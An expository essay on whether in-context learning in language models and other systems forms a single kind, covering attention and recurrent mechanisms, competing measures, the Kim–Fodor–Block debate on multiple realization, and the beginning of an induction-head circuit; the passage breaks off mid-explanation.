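# Is in-context learning one kind of thing? Mechanisms, architectures and shared generalizations

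## What counts as in-context learning

In-context learning is improvement at a task that a system draws from information in its input, while its weights, the numbers that training has set, stay fixed. The term grew up around large language models, which predict how a text continues, and the usual demonstration is a prompt that teaches a rule by example:

```
lamp → p4
garden → n6
stone → e5
cloud →
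```

A capable model continues the last line with "d5", the final letter of the word followed by its length. The rule is invented and has no practical use, so the training text is unlikely to contain it. Without the first three lines, the model would have almost no basis for answering "d5".

The examples change the network's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes from an input on the way to its prediction. The weights, which determine how the network computes those numbers, stay the same, so the rule does not carry over to a new prompt unless that prompt also includes the examples.

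In-weights learning is learning that is stored in a model's weights, also called parameters, during training. A model relies on it when it completes "The capital of France is" with no help from the rest of the prompt. Whether information is in the weights or the context can affect how a model generalizes from it. *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights* (2022) reports experiments on transformers, the architecture behind most large language models. Small transformers trained on controlled stimuli tended to generalize from information in their weights by a simple rule, and from information in the context by similarity to particular examples. The contrast was weaker in transformers trained on natural language, whose in-context generalization followed rules to a significant degree, more so in larger models.

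In-context and in-weight learning can often solve the same task, which makes them hard to tell apart from a model's behaviour. In-context learning can also appear early in training and later fade. *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) models this with a gate that chooses between an in-weight predictor and an in-context one, and a full transformer trained on the same simplified data behaved much as the model did. A correct answer after some examples is therefore weak evidence of in-context learning until the experimenter has shown that the weights alone would not have produced it.

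### How earlier text reaches later text

The examples can help only if information from the first three lines reaches the computation at the end of the fourth. Systems differ a good deal in how they get it there.

A language model reads text as tokens, chunks that are often a word or a piece of one. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, each of which computes new vectors from those below. In a transformer, the step that moves information between positions is attention. Each attention head, one of several such units in a layer, multiplies every token's vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The query stands for what the current position is looking for, the key for what an earlier position has to offer to such a search, and the value for the content it will pass on. The head takes the dot product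 of the current query *q* with each available key *k*ⱼ, a number that is large when the two vectors point the same way, and turns these scores into weights that add up to one:

aⱼ = exp(q · kⱼ) / Σᵢ exp(q · kᵢ)

An attention head's output is the weighted sum of the values, Σⱼ aⱼvⱼ. (Working models also scale the dot products.) At the final arrow of the prompt above, a head whose query matches the keys of the earlier arrows would copy information from those positions to the final one. Attention keeps the keys and values of the whole context available, so the memory it needs grows with the length of the text.

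A recurrent network has a different arrangement. It reads the tokens in order and keeps a recurrent state, a store of fixed size that it updates at every step, and at any moment this state is all that the network retains of the past. Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025), in *Nested Learning*, write out a simple case called linear attention, in which the state is a matrix *M*. At each step the network adds the product of the new value and key, and then reads the matrix with the query:

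Mₜ = Mₜ₋₁ + vₜkₜᵀ  and  yₜ = Mₜqₜ

If the matrix starts empty, the reading at step t is Σₛ (kₛ · qₜ)vₛ, summed over all steps so far. This closely resembles attention, since each earlier value is weighted by how well its key matches the query. But the matrix stays the same size however many tokens it has processed. Once it holds more keys than the key vectors have dimensions, the keys can no longer all be perpendicular, and the stored values begin to interfere with one another. State-space models such as Mamba, the main current alternatives to the transformer, also compress the past into a state of fixed size.

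Neither description includes learning. Whether a network with attention or a recurrent state does any in-context learning depends on its training and on how we measure such learning.

### Two measures that disagree

The older and more popular measure is how accuracy changes as examples are added. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, introduced GPT-3, a transformer with 175 billion parameters and 96 layers, and tested it without updating its weights. The prompt held only an instruction in the zero-shot condition, an instruction and one worked example in the one-shot condition, and typically ten to a hundred examples in the few-shot condition. One task was to recover a word from a string with a random punctuation mark or space between its letters. GPT-3 got 8.26% right with no examples, 45.4% with one and 67.2% in the few-shot condition. But when the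 task was to restore words spelled backwards, its accuracy stayed below half a percent in every condition.

Brown and colleagues took the gains on the scrambling tasks as a sign that the model really learns them at test time. They reasoned that it could barely do the tasks zero-shot and that such artificial puzzles were unlikely to appear in the training data, though they could not rule this out. Their general definition of "in-context learning" was more cautious, covering both learning a new task from scratch and recognizing a pattern from training. It also covered instructions, with or without examples, so the zero-shot condition is a case of in-context learning under their definition. People later came to equate the term with learning from a handful of examples.

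The other measure needs no tasks. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and its loss at a position is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that in fact came next. Loss tends to fall as a text goes on, because there is more to go on. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, turned this into a score:

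score = loss at the 500th token − loss at the 50th token, averaged over many texts

A more negative score means more in-context learning. They chose positions 50 and 500 somewhat arbitrarily. By the 50th token, a text has usually revealed its language and document type, so the score leaves out that easy early gain. Most of their models ended up with a loss about 0.4 nats (the unit of loss under natural logarithms) lower at position 500 than at position 50. This means the model gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the later position, taking the geometric average.

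The two measures give different results for the effect of model size. In the experiments of Brown and colleagues, which ran from 125 million parameters to 175 billion, larger models tended to gain more from examples. Olsson and colleagues found that their score was nearly constant from a tiny two-layer model up to one with 13 billion parameters, and only the one-layer models did worse. Measuring the loss at other positions gave much the same result. The large models were better at every position, but they had gained most of their advantage within the first ten tokens. The score subtracts one later loss from another, which cancels this early advantage. Olsson and colleagues also suspect that an improvement of 0.4 nats is harder to achieve from a lower starting loss, in which case equal scores would not mean equal ability.

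That comparison spans two families of models and could mislead. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) took both measurements on the same twelve language models, which ranged from 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They disabled chosen attention heads by replacing each head's output with its average, then measured accuracy on 19 tasks with ten examples each and, separately, the difference in loss between tokens 50 and 500. One set of heads was induction heads, which find earlier occurrences of the current token and copy what followed them. The other set carried a compact encoding of the task. They took care to keep the two sets separate. Disabling the task-encoding heads hurt few-shot accuracy badly, while in models above a billion parameters, disabling the induction heads did about as little harm as disabling random heads. In all but the smaller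 models, disabling the induction heads affected the loss difference more than disabling the task-encoding heads did, by a margin that shrank with model size. Yin and Steinhardt conclude that the two metrics "measure two very different things", and they propose calling the loss metric "token-loss difference" and keeping "in-context learning" for few-shot accuracy.

A claim that some mechanism "drives in-context learning" can be true on one measure and false on the other, even in the same network at the same time. This explains some of the apparent conflicts between studies, and a generalization about in-context learners has to be clear about which improvement it covers.

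### How wide to draw the boundary

Token-loss difference is a broad measure, because anything in the earlier text that makes the later text easier to predict lowers the loss, whether it is a list of examples, a character's name or the topic of an article. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *The broader spectrum of in-context learning*, propose defining in-context learning this broadly. On their view, learning from examples is a narrow special case in which the dependency between earlier and later text consists of parallel pairs.

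Their criterion concerns the task on which a system trains. Take the best possible predictor that sees the whole sequence so far, o₁ to oₜ, and the best possible predictor that sees only the present item oₜ and its position *t*. If the first has the lower expected loss, context is worth something, and Lampinen and colleagues call the task non-trivial:

E[loss with o₁, …, oₜ] < E[loss with oₜ and t alone]

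The second predictor is given the position because otherwise a system that always outputs the same fixed sequence would qualify. They suggest that any distribution of sequences that meets the condition will give rise to some kind of in-context learning.

Many behaviors meet this definition, including following an instruction and answering better after a prompt that casts the model as an expert translator. Coreference, which is matching a pronoun to the thing it stands for, also qualifies. In "The trophy does not fit in the suitcase because it is too big," the reader has to work out from the sentence whether "it" means the trophy or the suitcase. The minimal case is a memory task, in which the system sees an item, waits, and reproduces it. Lampinen and colleagues grant that this hardly seems to count as learning, but they point out that a network trained on the task can store and return vectors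 that never occurred in its training.

Lampinen and colleagues consider the objection that a term this broad is no longer informative. They start their reply with a case that most people would accept as learning, in which a model reads a definition of a truly new word and then answers questions with it correctly. A model that reads about unfamiliar people and then resolves the pronouns that refer to them is only a small step away. This is a good reply to anyone who wants a sharp line between learning and mere use of context. It is less helpful to someone who wants to know what the two ends of the spectrum have in common, because a series of small steps can connect things that share very little. Lampinen and colleagues recognize this problem. They warn that even n-gram models, which predict the next word from counts of short word sequences, adapt to context in a basic way but don't generalize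 in very interesting ways, and they urge researchers to study how far each kind of in-context learning generalizes.

Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) define in-context learning more narrowly in *CL-bench*. They use the term only for picking up simple patterns from examples and instructions, and call the acquisition of new knowledge from long, complicated material "context learning". Their test includes tasks such as deciding cases under the laws of a fictional country, with inputs that average about 10,000 tokens. Without the material, the model they tested solved fewer than 1% of the tasks. Since the information comes from the input and the weights do not change, context learning is a demanding form of in-context learning under this section's definition.

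At the other extreme, Behrouz and colleagues define in-context learning as a model's ability to adapt to and learn from a given context, whatever its architecture. They regard all architectures as associative memories, which map keys to values, and they count training itself as in-context learning with the entire training set as the context. This removes the contrast with in-weights learning. Some methods blur that contrast in practice, such as test-time training, which updates a model's weights on the input it is working on. Lampinen and colleagues accept that the distinction is partly an artefact of how engineers build and train current models. They keep it because learning through different mechanisms may generalize differently, as it does in transformers.

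The range of systems that count as in-context learners depends on the definition. Researchers mostly apply the few-shot reading to transformers trained on text, but it can include other architectures too. In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) found few-shot learning in both transformers and LSTMs, an older type of recurrent network, trained on the same synthetic data. The broad reading of Lampinen and colleagues adds the small recurrent language models of the early 1990s. Those networks could handle "Boys who Fred chases feed cats", where the verb "feed" has to agree with "boys" despite the clause between them.

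In an even stranger case, Floyd, Lopez Rios and colleagues (2026), in *In-context learning emerges in chemical reaction networks without attention*, simulated mixtures of reacting chemicals. The input sets the reaction rates, and the concentrations give the answer once they settle. The task was to tell which of several context items resembles a query item. After training, the networks did this with close to 100% accuracy, including on items from classes not used in training.

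Neither of the two standard measures fits these chemical networks. Each network receives a fixed number of context items all at once, so researchers can't track accuracy as examples are added or compare the loss at earlier and later positions. Floyd and colleagues instead test the networks on classes that were not in the training data. When trained on little data from a few tight, well-separated classes, the networks did fairly well on new items from those classes but poorly on new classes. They had memorized the training classes, which is in-weights learning, and the usual check on held-out data would not have revealed this.

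### Kinds and projectible generalizations

A narrow definition of in-context learning is attractive because the systems it covers will resemble one another in many respects, but the resemblance may have nothing to do with in-context learning. If every system in the category is a transformer trained on web text, then whatever they share could be due to the architecture or the training data. A wide definition removes that confusion but risks covering systems that have nothing interesting in common.

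A kind is a category whose members are alike enough that findings about some support conclusions about others. Copper is a kind because we can learn the melting point of pure copper by measuring one sample, whereas objects that weigh a kilogram have little else in common.

A generalization is projectible if its observed instances are evidence that it holds for unobserved ones. "Copper conducts electricity" is projectible, but "every guest at this party was born on a weekday" is not, because checking nine guests gives almost no evidence about the tenth.

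In-context learners may form a kind, or they may be unrelated systems that happen to reach the same result. Suppose experiments showed that transformers memorize when their training covers few distinct tasks and learn in context when it covers many. If in-context learners form a kind, we would have reason to expect the same of a recurrent network, or of a mixture of chemicals, before anyone had run the experiment. If they don't, each system needs its own investigation, and the common name is little more than a convenience. The definition doesn't settle this, because it specifies an improvement but not how a system achieves it. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim argued that when different mechanisms can satisfy a category in this way, findings about one member don't give us reason to expect the same of another.

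## Kim's argument against multiply realized kinds, and the replies

Kim was answering a view, held by most philosophers of mind at the time, that a science can have its own laws about things whose underlying mechanisms are quite different. Much of the support for this view came from Fodor's *Special Sciences* (1974). The special sciences are all the sciences other than basic physics, from biology to economics. Many philosophers had expected each of them to reduce to physics eventually, but Fodor thought that most probably never would, and that this was no defect.

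### Fodor's case for the special sciences

Fodor began with what a reduction would take. Suppose a special science has a law that anything with the property S₁ brings about something with the property S₂. To reduce it, we need a physical property that goes with S₁ as a matter of law, another that goes with S₂, and a law of physics that connects them:

```
S₁ → S₂               law of the special science
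S₁ ↔ P₁,  S₂ ↔ P₂     bridge laws
P₁ → P₂               law of physics
```

The trouble lies in the bridge laws. Fodor's example was Gresham's law, the rule in economics that bad money drives out good. Some people have paid with strings of wampum, others with dollar bills, and others by signing a check. Each payment is a physical event, and Fodor was happy to let physics explain it. But a physical description of all possible payments would be a long list of unlike things joined by "or", and it would be an astonishing accident if that list as a whole appeared in a law of physics. The bridge from economics to physics therefore looks more like this:

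S₁ ↔ P₁ or P₂ or … or Pₙ

Each item on the list can still lead, by its own physical law, to some item on the corresponding list for S₂. The economic law then holds in every case, through a different mechanism each time. Fodor denied that joining the physical laws with "or" produces another law. Sunlight makes green plants produce carbohydrates, and friction causes heat, but it isn't a law that sunlight on green plants or friction causes carbohydrates or heat.

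This picture allows exceptions. If one of the items on the list for S₁ does not lead to anything on the list for S₂, the special law fails there, and physics explains why. Economists could eliminate the exceptions by treating each physical form of money as a separate kind of monetary system, but then they would have no generalizations left. Fodor preferred to keep the broad categories and accept the exceptions. By the same reasoning, a generalization about in-context learners could be worth having even if it fails for a few architectures.

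Fodor also asked why things of different physical kinds shouldn't share some properties that enter into laws. Any two things have countless properties in common, so some of these might well support generalizations. This is a fair reply to someone who says such sharing is impossible, but it gives no reason to expect it in a particular case. Kim's argument relies on the lack of such a reason.

### Why green jadeite is poor evidence about jade

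Kim (1992), in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction*, granted that pain might have one physical basis in humans, another in reptiles and another in Martians, but argued that philosophers had not worked out the consequences of this idea. His example was jade, which people once took for a single mineral. It is two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, with different molecular structures.

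"Jade is green" looks like a law. It applies even to stones that don't exist, since anything that were jade would be green. But a law should also be projectible, meaning that each green sample is evidence that the next will be green. Suppose we found that all of the millions of green samples on record were jadeite. We would have excellent evidence that jadeite is green, but none about nephrite. On Kim's view, "Jade is green" is really two laws, and our observations were evidence for only one of them.

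He traced the problem to the hidden "or". If we allowed ourselves to project over any category of the form "F or H", we could confirm almost anything for free:

1. We observe many Fs, and all of them are G. This confirms "All Fs are G."
2. Every F is also a thing that is F or H. So the same observations confirm "Everything that is F or H is G."
3. That statement implies "All Hs are G."
4. We have now confirmed a claim about Hs without looking at a single H.

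The step from 2 to 4 relies on the principle that whatever follows from a well-confirmed statement is itself well confirmed. In *Anti-Reductionism Slaps Back* (1996), Ned Block illustrates the result with hypothetical records of 50,000 arthritis patients, all of whom ibuprofen has helped. Every one of them also fits the category "has arthritis or lupus". If that category were projectible, the records would support giving ibuprofen for lupus, although they contain no information about lupus.

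The obvious objection is that we can split any respectable category in the same way. Emeralds are either African or non-African, so "All emeralds are green" is equivalent to "All African emeralds are green and all non-African emeralds are green", and nobody thinks it any less of a law. Kim replied that joining two groups with "or" does no harm when the groups are alike. African and non-African emeralds are, we believe, similar in the ways that matter, but jadeite and nephrite are not. Projection fails only where the category is heterogeneous, meaning its members lack the similarity we expect of a single kind.

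The reply is sound, but it depends on what "heterogeneous" means. In a footnote, Kim suggests defining two kinds as heterogeneous if and only if their disjunction (the category "one or the other") is not a kind. On that definition, we can't first observe that two mechanisms are heterogeneous and then infer that findings about one don't carry over to the other, because the two claims are nearly equivalent. We need an independent way to tell whether the mechanisms differ in the ways that matter.

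### Causal powers and local reduction

Kim's principle of causal individuation holds that things belong to the same scientific kind insofar as they have similar causal powers. Chemists treat jadeite and nephrite as distinct because a mineral's microscopic structure determines so much of what it does.

A second principle, causal inheritance, connects this to realization. When a system is in pain by virtue of some physical state, that instance of pain has exactly the causal powers of the physical state. The principle applies only to individual instances and doesn't identify pain in general with anything physical. Kim argued that denying it means believing in causal powers that emerge at the higher level with no explanation at the lower one, which he thought a serious physicalist would find intolerable.

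It follows that pains with the same physical basis belong together, and that pains whose bases have different causal powers belong to different kinds. Pain in general then breaks up into as many kinds as it has bases. Some philosophers hope to avoid this by saying that pain is a single, more abstract property: being in some state or other that has the typical causes and effects of pain. Kim answered that this property is still a disjunction, because having one or another of the properties P₁ to Pₙ simply is having P₁ or P₂ or … or Pₙ.

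Kim's own test case was the claim that sharp pains at random intervals cause anxiety. Suppose psychologists have confirmed this many times in humans. It holds because of how human brains are wired. Martian brains are wired differently, so Kim saw no reason to expect the claim to be true of Martians just because it is true of us.

This leaves us with local reduction, in which physiologists can explain human psychology by human brains and Martian psychology by whatever Martians have. Each of these theories can succeed. A theory of all pain is only the conjunction of the local ones, and Kim warns anyone who uses it to "be careful, above all, with your inductions." On Kim's view pain can still exist, just as tables exist even though no science has laws about tables as such.

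Kim concedes that the physical basis of a mental state may differ between two people, or change in one person after an injury. If people differed enough, a general human psychology would be impossible. He considers it a fortunate fact that they don't, so we need empirical evidence as well as his argument to determine how wide the useful categories are.

### In-context learners in place of jade

The definition of in-context learning leaves the mechanism open, much as a functional definition of pain does. Among the mechanisms that researchers have proposed are matching and copying by induction heads, and a computation equivalent to steps of gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights in training. Let M₁ and M₂ be two such mechanisms. Let G be some finding, such as a shift from memorizing to in-context learning as the training tasks become more varied. Kim's argument then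 becomes:

1. Some in-context learners work by M₁ and others by M₂.
2. Each of them behaves as it does because of its own mechanism. Being an in-context learner adds no further causal powers.
3. M₁ and M₂ differ in the causal powers that matter to G.
4. So G in systems that work by M₁ is no evidence for G in systems that work by M₂.
5. "In-context learners show G" is therefore two separate generalizations, and each needs its own evidence.

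In terms of probability, a finding projects from one mechanism to the other when

P(G holds for M₂ | G holds for M₁) > P(G holds for M₂)

and line 4 amounts to saying that the two sides are equal.

Line 2 is hard to deny for a neural network, whose output follows from its weights and its input by arithmetic. Line 3 is more open to question, because it is an empirical claim that a description of the mechanisms doesn't establish. If we run the same trained network on chips from two manufacturers, the electronics differ, but hardly anything about its in-context learning depends on the difference. With respect to G, the two chips are like African and non-African emeralds. *Multiple Realizability* (Polger 2024), which defines the term in its title for cognitive scientists, accordingly requires more than one "relevantly different" realizer.

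Whether a difference between mechanisms is relevant depends on the generalization. The difference in memory between a transformer and a recurrent network is relevant to how much each can recall from a long text, but it may be irrelevant to how either responds to a more varied set of training tasks. The same two mechanisms can satisfy line 3 for one finding and fail it for another, so we can't settle whether in-context learners are one kind just by listing their mechanisms.

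The step to line 4 also has a weakness. Someone who knows that line 3 is true may be right to ignore the evidence from M₁. But if a researcher doesn't yet know whether it's true, G might, for all they can tell, come from something the two mechanisms share, so finding G in one should raise the probability of finding it in the other, if only slightly. This is easy to miss in Kim's jade case because we already know that the minerals differ chemically, and we have a well-tested theory that explains the properties of minerals by their chemistry. Nobody has a comparable theory of which properties of a neural network depend on which of its mechanisms.

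### Open and closed lists

In *Special sciences: Still autonomous after all these years*, Fodor (1997) argued, according to Block, that jade is a poor model for pain. Jadeite and nephrite are the only substances that could ever have been jade, but a creature made of silicon might feel pain even if none ever has.

"In-context learner" is open in this sense. The chemical reaction networks of Floyd and colleagues meet the definition, but nobody listing mechanisms from work on language models would have thought to include them.

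Block thinks that the distinction helps Kim, since an open list is an even less plausible basis for projection than a closed one. This seems right as a reply to Fodor, because an open category always has room for another mechanism, however many we examine. The members of such a category all do the same thing, but this doesn't by itself make them alike in other ways. Block's example is sleeping drugs. Secobarbital and diazepam are chemically different and cause sleep in different ways. If a laboratory found that every sleep-inducing substance it had tested was carcinogenic, and all the samples turned out to be secobarbital, it would have learned very little about diazepam.

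Defending himself against Kim, Fodor asked, "So then, why is there anything except physics?" Loewer (2009) took the title of his paper, *Why is there anything except physics?*, from this question. It is a puzzle for anyone who wants general laws about in-context learning. If each system's behaviour follows from its own mechanism, why should systems with different mechanisms ever obey the same generalization?

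### Limits on possible solutions

Block's explanation is that the lists are less mixed than either Fodor or Kim supposed, because the laws of nature limit the ways of making something that fits a given description. He calls this the Disney Principle, since teacups think and talk in Disney films, but in the real world anything that can think needs more structure than a teacup. A simple logic gate can be made of almost anything, including cats, mice and cheese, but there may be far fewer ways to make a system that thinks. Block guesses that such a system couldn't be entirely liquid or gas, though he admits he has little basis for the guess. The chemical networks are a reason not to rely on guesses like this, although sorting items into classes is much simpler than thinking.

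Forces of convergence also make realizers more alike. Natural selection has produced eyes more than once, schoolchildren reach the same understanding of fractions by different routes, and pen designers make sure that pens don't dissolve in ink. Block doubts that these forces alone would make realizers deeply similar. There are no deep scientific laws about pens, because pens are easy to make and can be made in many ways. Deep similarities arise when a process pushes towards a result that can be reached in only a few ways. An eye, for example, has to carry light to a sensitive surface without losing the information in it, and few materials are transparent enough.

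We need both halves of the explanation, because it is too easy to invent stories about what selection favours. For example, one could argue that evolution would make pain distracting, since an animal that attends to an injury will do something about it, or that it would not, since an animal fleeing a predator does better to ignore a sprained ankle. A trait may also be a by-product that selection never favoured. If there are only a few ways to build an eye, eyes that evolved separately will share even their by-products.

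Block then divides the properties of mental states into two sorts. Systems share a design property (he writes "D property") because selection, learning or design pushes them towards it within the limits of what is possible. A system has a realization property only because of how it happens to carry out its function.

Aerodontalgia is a realization property. In the Second World War, some pilots in unpressurized planes felt toothache when their sinuses expanded, and US Air Force dentists connected it to old dental work done without a local anaesthetic. Stimulating the lining of the nose had brought back the pain of that work. Selection is very unlikely to have favoured this response, since our ancestors did not fly. It probably reflects some peculiarity of human nerves, and we have little reason to expect it in a creature that feels pain by other means. Another realization property is found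 in amputees who feel a touch on the cheek as a touch on the missing hand. Signals from the cheek spread into the adjacent brain area that used to receive signals from the hand.

His example of a design property comes from the psychologist Roger Shepard. An animal that has learned to respond to one stimulus will also respond to similar ones, less often as the similarity decreases. Shepard placed stimuli in an abstract space in which distance *d* stands for psychological difference, and found that the probability of generalizing falls off roughly exponentially:

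g(d) ≈ exp(−k · d)

Here *k* sets how fast the curve falls. Distance in these spaces is either straight-line distance or "city block" distance, which adds up the differences along each dimension. The curve fits how pigeons judge colours and how people tell Morse code signals apart, among other cases. Shepard also showed that a good engineer would build in the same curve, given a few simple assumptions about the environment and a creature's needs. One of these assumptions involves Bayesian inference. Block expects the next evolved creature, and even an artificial one with general intelligence, to show the same curve.

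Shepard's result applies broadly because of its second part, the derivation. Twelve curves from a handful of species would, on their own, be modest support for a law about every creature that generalizes. The derivation explains why the curve should appear wherever its assumptions hold, whatever the creature is made of. We should therefore look for exceptions in creatures for which the assumptions are false. Block cautions that most of experimental psychology isn't like this, because Shepard's law can be worked out largely by thought.

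For in-context learners, training plays the role of selection by adjusting the weights to improve prediction, so any property that good prediction requires may be a design property. Interference between stored items in a small recurrent state looks more like a realization property, since a transformer has no such bottleneck. Most findings are harder to classify. For example, a preference for recent examples might come from the way a network encodes position, but it might also be learned because it improves prediction on texts in which recent words are usually the most informative.

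### Kinds by degrees

Block concludes that whether a category is a kind depends on which properties we are asking about. Perception is a kind with respect to stimulus generalization, and much less of one with respect to where an amputee will feel a touch. Similarity comes in degrees, so being a kind does too. He applies this even to jade. Jadeite and nephrite look alike, and there must be some limits on what can give a stone that look. A million green samples of jadeite therefore give us a little reason to expect green nephrite, but very little reason to expect any deeper resemblance.

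Block makes two concessions in giving this answer. He accepts that perception is both a kind and multiply realized, but thinks there is probably no science of all possible perception. He also gives up Kim's close link between projection and causation. We can project from the pens we have examined to other pens because designers keep putting the same features together, but that doesn't make being a pen a cause of anything. Similarly, we could have good reason to expect the next in-context learner to resemble the last without supposing that being an in-context learner is itself a causal power, so line 2 of the restated argument can stand.

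This reply to Kim is the most useful one for in-context learning because it turns one large question into many smaller ones that experiments can address. But Block admits that he has no measure of how strong the limits are in any given case. Without one, researchers could classify properties after seeing the results, calling a property a design property if it appeared in two systems and a realization property if it did not. The distinction can predict results only if researchers classify the property before testing for it and give a reason why the task or the available solutions should lead to it.

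Two systems may also share a realization property because they inherited it. Block notes that a creature with a different kind of pain might still have a quirk like aerodontalgia if it got the quirk from an ancestor of ours. Language models have something like a common ancestry too, since many are transformers trained on similar text. A peculiarity that these models all share may come from their common design and not be evidence about in-context learning.

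### Selection cannot see mechanisms

More recent critics have tended to question whether multiple realization happens at all, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability*. In 2000 the philosopher Lawrence Shapiro posed a dilemma for it, which Rosenberg sets out and answers in *On Multiple Realization and the Special Sciences* (2001). If the supposed realizers perform their function through the same causal feature, the function reduces to that feature, and there is only one realizer with superficial variations. If they work in different ways, they share only the function, and there are no empirical laws about them. Either way, we don't get an independent science with its own laws.

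Shapiro argues that if eyes work by different mechanisms, we can say nothing about eyes in general except that they are for seeing. He still considers the category useful, because comparing a camera eye like ours with an insect's compound eye helps us find out which features of each matter for seeing. Rosenberg objects that this makes "eye" merely a name for a set of things that need explaining. Defenders of the special sciences wanted their categories to be part of the explanation.

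The dilemma counts against empty generalizations. "In-context learners perform better with informative context than without it" is true of every in-context learner, whatever its mechanism, because it repeats the definition. A result worth projecting has to go beyond the definition. But Shapiro's second horn assumes that different mechanisms can share a function and nothing else of interest. Block denies this, and Shepard's curve is an example of a generalization that isn't part of the definition of perception.

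Rosenberg quotes another counterexample from the philosopher Philip Kitcher. Genes on different chromosomes pass to offspring independently of one another. Kitcher explains this by an abstract process in which things come in pairs, the members of each pair swap corresponding parts, and one member of each pair is then drawn. In any such process, parts from different pairs turn up independently, whatever the things are made of. But the explanation applies only to systems that fit the abstract description, and someone has to check that a new system does.

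Rosenberg expects realizers to differ, and his reason is also natural selection. Selection acts on the effects of variants, so it doesn't favor either of two structures with the same effect. Over time it will produce different structures that serve the same function. Biologists could say that all genes are made of DNA until they found viruses with RNA genes. Prions, the proteins behind mad cow disease, pass on their shape without any nucleic acid. Arms races between competing organisms speed this up, because each new trait changes the conditions for the others. Rosenberg concludes that a generalization linking a function to its mechanism is at best true for a while.

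Block and Rosenberg start from the same process but expect opposite results, because they disagree about how many good solutions a task has. A process that is blind to mechanism will keep finding the same solutions if there are only a few, and will find different ones if there are many. Rosenberg's point about blindness applies well to neural networks, because the loss depends only on a model's predictions, not on how it makes them. His point about arms races applies less well, since in ordinary training on a fixed body of text, the task doesn't change in response to what the network has learned. Systems with the same training may therefore have different mechanisms, but this alone doesn't tell us that their other properties will differ.

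### Two mechanisms in one system

Most of these examples concern different mechanisms in different creatures, but a single system can also have more than one, and neuroscientists often find such cases. Some patients with amnesia can't remember new facts or events but can still learn new skills, which led researchers to divide memory into declarative and procedural kinds. The assumption behind such divisions is that scientists must split a kind once they discover that one of its mechanisms can work without the others. Carl Craver, in *Dissociable Realization and Kind Splitting* (2004), argued that this inference has limits.

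Damage to one eye leaves the other working, but nobody concludes that left-eyed and right-eyed vision are different kinds. A kind is worth splitting when its parts follow different generalizations. Declarative and procedural memory do, since they differ in what they store and in how people acquire it.

Yin and Steinhardt offer a candidate for such a split. They propose reserving the name "in-context learning" for few-shot accuracy and treating the token-loss difference separately. This is reasonable if the two respond differently to training or scale, and don't merely depend on different attention heads. Olsson and colleagues found that the loss score is nearly constant across model sizes, which suggests that the two do respond differently. Accepting the split wouldn't imply that few-shot learning is a single kind, or that it must be split again whenever someone finds two mechanisms that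 produce the same answer.

### What one realizer can teach

McGrath and Russin (2024), in *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning*, give a reason to study individual mechanisms of in-context learning even if different systems do it by different means. Both sides of the older debate, they argue, mistakenly assumed that if a capacity has many realizers, the details of any one are irrelevant to understanding it. Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn dismissed neural networks in 1988 as at best "mere implementations" of the symbolic processes that psychologists study. William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale reasoned in the other direction in 1999 that, because neuroscience has plainly helped psychology, mental states can't be multiply realized.

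McGrath and Russin distinguish two kinds of autonomy. Psychology has ontological autonomy if its categories don't match up one to one with categories of brain states, and they agree that multiple realization supports this. It has methodological autonomy if psychologists can and must work without attention to the brain, which they argue doesn't follow from multiple realization. They use chess as an example. People play it with wooden pieces, with coconuts in the sand and on computers, so no physical property makes something a pawn. The shape of the pieces is irrelevant to a player who knows the rules, but someone working out the rules by watching gets a valuable clue from the fact that the eight pieces in the front row all look the same. That clue is still useful for the wooden set even though coconuts might not offer it.

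Researchers who study in-context learning are in the position of the person watching, because they have no complete statement of what the capacity involves. Taking one transformer apart may reveal that the capacity has components nobody thought to separate. Such a discovery can suggest what to look for in a state-space model, even if the two systems have no mechanism in common, but researchers still have to test whether it holds there. McGrath and Russin don't try to show that what we learn from one realizer will be true of the others, so their argument doesn't count against Kim's.

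They also regard deep networks as the most plausible examples so far of artificial realizations of human mental capacities, though they grant that nobody has conclusively demonstrated this for any particular network. Kim and Block had to argue about heterogeneity from imagined cases, such as Martians, and a few biological ones. Much of the heterogeneity in in-context learning can be studied experimentally, because researchers can train several architectures on the same data, inspect their internals and disable parts of them.

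### Questions to put to the evidence

Kim's argument applies only if the mechanisms really differ, and they may not. Two research groups can describe the same computation in different terms, and a description of what a system achieves may be compatible with several descriptions of how it does so. For instance, an account of in-context learning as Bayesian inference need not compete with an account of the circuits that carry it out. If the mechanisms are distinct, we still have to ask whether the difference affects the generalization at issue. The best way to find out is to change the mechanism and see whether the finding changes too.

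We also need to check which properties the systems share, one property at a time. Equal accuracy on a task shows that two architectures both perform the function, but we knew that when we called them in-context learners. We learn more if they make the same errors, or if the same change in their training data makes in-context learning appear or fade in both. Failures are also informative, since a regularity that holds in transformers but not in recurrent networks is still a useful generalization about transformers, much as there can be a science of human pain.

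Systems may share a property because the task requires it and there are few ways to meet that requirement. In that case, we can expect the property in a system that no one has examined yet. But if the systems inherited it from a common design or common data, their agreement is little evidence about a system with neither, such as a mixture of chemicals. To separate these explanations, researchers need systems that share the task and as little else as possible.

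## Induction heads: matching and copying

The best-understood mechanism of in-context learning is a pair of attention heads that continues a repeated sequence. After "A B C A", the pair makes B more probable as the next token because B followed A earlier. This works for any tokens, even two that never appeared together in training, so the heads can't be relying on a stored table of which token usually follows which.

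### The circuit on a short sequence

A transformer keeps one vector for each position in the text, and each attention head adds its output to those vectors. At the second A, a head has to attend to the B. But the vector for B initially has no information about the token before it, so a single layer of ordinary attention has nothing there to match with the second A. The circuit therefore needs two heads in different layers.

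*The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (Edelman, Edelman et al., 2024) gives explicit weights for such a network. Each vector has three parts, which hold the token, its predecessor and the prediction. Let xᵢ be the token at position i, with xᵢ · xⱼ equal to 1 if the two tokens are the same and 0 if they differ. Let *c* be a number that sets how sharply a head focuses.

The first head, called a previous-token head, goes by position alone. It gives a score of *c* to the position just before the current one and 0 to the rest, so for large *c* nearly all its attention lands there. It copies what it finds into the second compartment:

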